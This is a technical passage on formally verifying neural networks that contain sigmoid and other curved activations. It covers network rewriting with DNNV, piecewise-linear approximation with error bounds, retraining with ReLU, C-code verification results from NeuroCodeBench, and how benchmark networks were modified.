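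*Batch normalization* is another layer that a user can often remove. During training it rescales a neuron's weighted sum using the mean and variance of the current batch of data. After training, these numbers are fixed, so the layer computes

$$\gamma\,\frac{(w \cdot x + b) - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

with constants $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$. This is still a weighted sum plus a constant, so a single layer with weights $\gamma w/\sigma$ and bias $\gamma(b-\mu)/\sigma + \beta$ does the same job. With $\gamma = 4$, $\sigma = 2$, $\mu = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ becomes $2x_1 + 2x_2$.

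### What DNNV automated

Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, present a framework that makes such changes automatically. It takes an ONNX network and a property, rewrites both for a chosen verifier, runs the verifier, and checks any counterexample on the network. Besides folding batch normalization into the preceding layer, it has six other rewrites:

- remove operations that do nothing, such as flattening data that is already flat;
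- merge a matrix multiplication and the addition after it into one operation;
- merge two consecutive linear layers with no activation function between them;
- merge two consecutive convolutions in certain special cases;
- move separate padding into the convolution or pooling layer that follows;
- move an activation function ahead of an operation that only reshapes the data.

DNNV also rewrites properties for verifiers that accept only one kind. For the property $y \le 0.5$, it would add a neuron that computes $r = \max(0,\, c - y)$, where $c$ is the smallest number above 0.5 that the computer can store. The neuron's output is zero exactly when the property fails, so the verifier only has to prove that $r$ stays above zero. DNNV splits a property with several conditions into several such problems, and the property holds if the verifier proves all of them.

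Shriver and colleagues tested 13 verifiers on 19 benchmarks with and without DNNV, counting only whether each verifier could run. They excluded 24 of the 247 verifier-benchmark pairs as impossible. Of the remaining 223, 68 ran without help and 166 ran through DNNV, a rise from 30% to 74%. With DNNV, Planet could run on 16 benchmarks instead of 5, and nnenum on 13 instead of 1.

The 24 excluded pairs all involved activation functions other than ReLU. They pair eight verifiers, including Marabou and nnenum, with three benchmarks that contain some sigmoid and tanh networks. DNNV could not make these networks usable because its rewrites preserve the function the network computes, and no such rewrite turns a sigmoid into a ReLU. The study counted the other five tools, VeriNet and four methods from the ERAN family, as able to handle these activations, so sigmoid support was available in 2021.

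DNNV is now mainly of historical interest. Of the 13 verifiers it supports, only nnenum entered the 2026 competition, and VNN-LIB has replaced much of DNNV's translation of properties. Whether anyone still maintains DNNV is unconfirmed. Its first developer, David Shriver, entered the 2026 competition with Agate, which combines a network and its property into a single model. He doesn't call Agate a successor to DNNV in the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce.

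A verifier can also help simplify a network. According to *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (2019), the tool NNSimplify used one to make networks substantially smaller. Its developers also planned simplifications that would change a network's output, using the verifier to check that the change stayed within acceptable bounds. NNSimplify needs a verifier that can already handle the network, so it doesn't help when the verifier doesn't support sigmoid.

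### Replacing the sigmoid with line segments

A ReLU verifier can handle a sigmoid network if straight segments replace each curve and the property allows for the error. Let $p$ be the replacement and $e$ the largest difference between $p(z)$ and $s(z)$ over the inputs that the neuron can receive. The example network then becomes

$$\hat y = p(x_1 + x_2) - p(x_1 - x_2).$$

Each neuron contributes an error of at most $e$, so $\hat y$ differs from the true output by at most $2e$. To prove $y \le 0.5$, the verifier must prove

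$$\hat y \le 0.5 - 2e.$$

With $e = 0.02$, the target is 0.46, which is below the true maximum of 0.462, so the proof may fail even though the property holds. With $e = 0.005$, the target is 0.49 and $\hat y$ can be at most $0.462 + 0.01 = 0.472$, so the property is provable however the segments are chosen. In general, the property is always provable if $e$ is at most a quarter of the property's margin, or about 0.0095 here.

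A larger error doesn't always prevent a proof. The next table gives three replacements on the interval from −2 to 2.

| Replacement for the sigmoid | Largest error $e$ | Target | Maximum of $\hat y$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one line, $0.5 + 0.190z$ | 0.041 | 0.418 | 0.381 | proven |
| three segments: slope 0.25 from −1 to 1, slope 0.125 outside | 0.019 | 0.462 | 0.500 | not proven |
| eight chords, each 0.5 wide | 0.003 | 0.494 | 0.462 | proven |

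The single line has the largest error, but it lies below the sigmoid at 1 and above it at −1, so it underestimates the output at the point (0, 1), where the true maximum occurs. The three segments lie above the sigmoid at 1 and below it at −1, so they overestimate the output there. With them, the verifier would return (0, 1) as a counterexample, but it is false because the original network outputs 0.462 at that point. A counterexample is certain to be real only if $\hat y$ exceeds $0.5 + 2e$.

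The user must calculate $e$ as a guaranteed maximum, because an estimate from sample points could be too small and make the proof unsound. This maximum is easy to calculate for chords. With the earlier estimate of $0.012w^2$ for a chord of width $w$, segments 0.6 wide are enough for $e = 0.005$. The constants 0 and 1 are within 0.005 of the curve below −5.3 and above 5.3, respectively.

Most ReLU verifiers have no operation for "segments", but a sum of ReLUs can express them. On the interval from −2 to 2, the three segments in the table are

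$$p(z) = 0.125 + 0.125\max(0, z+2) + 0.125\max(0, z+1) - 0.125\max(0, z-1).$$

Each new term changes the slope at one point. A replacement with $k$ segments needs $k$ ReLUs, so the eight-chord version of the example has 16 hidden neurons instead of two. They all fit in one layer, so the network remains shallow.

### How the error grows through further layers

In a deeper network, an error in one layer changes the inputs to the next. The sigmoid's slope is never more than ¼, so a change in a neuron's input causes at most a quarter of that change in its output. The replacement then adds its own error of up to $e$:

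$$|s(z) - p(\hat z)| \;\le\; |s(z) - s(\hat z)| + |s(\hat z) - p(\hat z)| \;\le\; \tfrac14|z - \hat z| + e.$$

Let $E_k$ be a bound on the error of every neuron in hidden layer $k$. Let $r_k$ be the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any neuron in that layer. Then

$$E_1 = e, \qquad E_{k+1} = e + \frac{r_{k+1}}{4}\,E_k.$$

The final error is at most $E_k$ for the last hidden layer times the sum of the absolute values of the output weights. In the example, this gives $2e$, as before.

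| Sum of absolute weights into each neuron | Error after layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $e$ | $1.5e$ | $1.75e$ |
| 4 | $e$ | $2e$ | $3e$ |
| 20 | $e$ | $6e$ | $31e$ |

A hundred incoming weights of size 0.2 are enough to reach the last row. With $e = 0.005$, the error in the third layer could then be as large as 0.155. Reducing it to 0.005 requires making $e$ 31 times smaller. The error of a chord falls with the square of its width, so every neuron would need between five and six times as many segments.

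These bounds assume that all the errors add up in the worst way, which may be impossible. A more precise method gives each sigmoid neuron an extra input $d$, which can take any value between $-e$ and $e$, and replaces the neuron's output with $p(z) + d$. The verifier then checks the original property and can account for errors that cancel. The result covers every sigmoid network within the allowed error, including the original. The verifier must handle one more input per sigmoid neuron, as well as the additional ReLUs.

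Approximation is therefore most practical when the network is shallow, its weights are moderate, and the property holds by a wide margin. Even then, a verifier with its own rule for the sigmoid is usually simpler to use, because it bounds the error separately for each neuron and input region.

### Retraining with ReLU

Another option is to train a new network with ReLU in place of the sigmoid. Any ReLU verifier can then check it, but the proof applies only to the new network. Even if the two networks agree on all the training data, they can behave differently between the data points, where a verifier is supposed to provide information.

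Keeping the old weights and changing only the activation function is worse because it can make a true property false, as happened in the ReLU version of the running example.

Retraining with ReLU makes sense if the retrained network is the one that will be used. A designer who has not yet deployed a network can choose the activation function with verification in mind, measure the accuracy again, and verify the final weights. If a sigmoid network is already in a product or has been tested in a published study, a proof about a retrained version does not apply to the original.

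### Verifying the program code

The last option leaves the network alone and changes the type of tool. A converter writes the network as a C program, and a software verifier checks the program. Sena and colleagues took this approach with their vowel network. The example network looks like this, with the declarations of the verifier's special functions left out:

```c
#include <math.h>

float s(float z) { return 1.0f / (1.0f + expf(-z)); }

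int main() {
  float x1 = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
  float x2 = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
  __VERIFIER_assume(x1 >= -1.0f && x1 <= 1.0f);
  __VERIFIER_assume(x2 >= -1.0f && x2 <= 1.0f);
  float y = s(x1 + x2) - s(x1 - x2);
  if (y > 0.5f) reach_error();
  return 0;
}
```

The first two special calls stand for arbitrary inputs, and the next two restrict them to the square. The property holds if no input makes the program reach `reach_error`. For larger networks, onnx2c converts ONNX files to C, and keras2c converts Keras models.

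A software verifier accepts the sigmoid as code, but it also needs a model of `expf`, which C programs get from the standard mathematical library, `math.h`. Many verifiers have only a rough model of this function. If the model specifies only that `expf` is never negative, the verifier has to allow each sigmoid to be anything from 0 to 1. It would then allow $y$ to be close to 1 and report a violation that doesn't exist.

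*NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues, 2023) tested how often such problems occur. The team wrote 607 properties of C programs, including 32 neural networks, and knew the correct verdict for each property. All six software verifiers they tried gave many incorrect answers, and incomplete support for `math.h` was a likely reason.

The 2025 successor, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 properties. Manino and colleagues ran the 2024 versions of eight verifiers on it, with 15 minutes of processor time per property. On average, a verifier decided 11% of the properties correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest. The published results are grouped by category, which limits comparison of activation functions. The table shows the two tools with the most correct verdicts.

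| Category | Activations | Properties | CBMC: correct | CBMC: incorrect | ESBMC: correct | ESBMC: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single activation functions | ten, including sigmoid, tanh and ReLU | 57 | 23 | 33 | 27 | 0 |
| Hopfield networks | tanh or softsign | 80 | 36 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Five other kinds of network | ReLU | 631 | 221 | 24 | 38 | 0 |

On Hopfield networks, which are recurrent networks that repair corrupted patterns, 40% of CBMC's verdicts were wrong, compared with about 10% on the ReLU networks. The two groups also differ in size and structure, so the activation function may explain only part of the gap. ESBMC decided none of the Hopfield properties. Half of the Hopfield networks use softsign, which needs only an absolute value and a division, so missing library functions can't be the only reason ESBMC failed. No category contains complete networks with the ordinary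 sigmoid.

Other tools rejected curved functions more explicitly. CPAChecker stopped at tanh with an "unsupported feature" message, and 2LS rejected any program that used a function on its list of disallowed functions, which includes the exponential.

Manino and colleagues also tried supplying the missing functions as C code. Over the whole benchmark, code from the MUSL library reduced CBMC's incorrect verdicts from 121 to 25, but also reduced its correct ones from 371 to 354. ESBMC's correct verdicts fell from 162 to 147, and three incorrect ones appeared. The added code defines each function exactly, but makes the program longer and harder to analyse.

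Size is a serious limit even for networks without curved functions. ESBMC decided 16 properties in one family of ReLU networks with two hidden layers, ten of them for the smallest networks, whose layers are four neurons wide. For wider layers, it found some counterexamples but completed no proofs. CBMC decided 80 of the 331 properties in two categories taken from VNN-COMP, whose networks have 64 to 512 neurons each. The other seven tools decided none of these.

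ESBMC's results also differed between versions. The 2025 version decided 231 properties correctly and 10 incorrectly, while the 2026 version decided 114 correctly and none incorrectly. The researchers who made the benchmark all help to develop ESBMC, but they ran it without changes for the comparison.

Unlike an ordinary verifier's proof, a proof about the C program covers rounding, but it may not hold for other implementations of the network. ONNX doesn't fix the order of additions and multiplications, so another program for the same network may round differently. The C standard also leaves the accuracy of functions such as `expf` to each library. When Manino and colleagues converted the VNN-COMP networks, they had to drop two of 208 violated properties because none of the known counterexamples to those two still worked in C.

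A software verifier is worth trying on a network with a few neurons if rounding matters. Any counterexample needs to be checked by running the program on it, since many of the tools' errors were false alarms.

### Networks that benchmark designers have adapted

Benchmark designers face the same difficulties as users, and some change their networks before publishing them. A result on such a benchmark may therefore not apply to the system that motivated the benchmark. The first five rows of the table come from descriptions in Ladner et al., and the last comes from NeuroCodeBench.

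| Benchmark | Change | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | extra layers calculate part of the property | the original network |
| ml4acopf | extra layers check the physical limits | the original predictor |
| NN4Sys, database indexes | one large network replaces a tree of networks | the large network |
| ViT | batch normalization replaces layer normalization, with fewer layers and attention heads | small transformers built for the benchmark |
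| LSNC-ReLU | a ReLU network replaces the equations of motion | the controller with a learned model of the aircraft |
| Hopfield networks | tanh or softsign replaces a step function | the smooth version |

The changes in the first two rows don't weaken the claim. For LinearizeNN, a verifier must check whether the output of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft stays close to a set of linear formulas. The allowed output therefore depends on the input, which version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could not express. The designers added a connection that carries the inputs to the end of the network, and a linear layer that compares the output with the formulas.

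In ml4acopf, the property involves sines and cosines, which the property language didn't support either, so the designers moved that calculation into the network. The property is still about the original ReLU predictor, but a ReLU-only verifier fails on the benchmark because the network now includes the property's sines and cosines.

NN4Sys makes a change that does affect the claim. A learned database index can consist of several small networks arranged in a tree, where the first network's prediction decides which network runs next. NN4Sys instead trains one larger network to do the whole task, because its designers found this switch inconvenient or impossible for verifiers to handle. A proof that the larger network's prediction error is small does not apply to a database that uses the tree.

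The image transformers in the ViT benchmark use batch normalization instead of *layer normalization* for a similar reason. Layer normalization calculates the mean and variance from the current input, so it divides one input-dependent quantity by another. Batch normalization uses fixed numbers after training and can be merged into the neighbouring weights. This changes the architecture, and the designers trained the transformers in their modified form. The two networks classify about 60% and 62% of unaltered images correctly. They still contain softmax and products of variables, so the benchmark still tests curved operations, but success on it doesn't show that a verifier can handle a standard transformer.

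LSNC-ReLU makes the largest change, because it replaces a physical system's equations of motion with a neural network. The benchmark concerns a controller for a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, simplified to two dimensions. The aim is to prove that the aircraft settles into a stable state. The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, which gives every state a number that must fall as the system moves. Checking this requires a model of how the aircraft moves. The real equations contain trigonometric functions, so the designers trained a shallow ReLU network to approximate them. The complete benchmark network has only 275 parameters, and ReLU is its only nonlinear function.

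A proof on LSNC-ReLU shows that the controller stabilises the learned model. Extending the proof to the real equations would require a guaranteed bound on the model's error, and the Lyapunov function would have to fall by enough at every step to offset that error. This is the same allowance as the $2e$ in the sigmoid example. The benchmark's description gives no such bound, so its results measure how well verifiers handle the ReLU problem but don't show whether the actual aircraft is stable.

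The Hopfield networks changed in the opposite direction. They traditionally use a step function, which consists of two flat pieces, but the converter keras2c didn't support it, so the designers chose the curved functions tanh and softsign instead.
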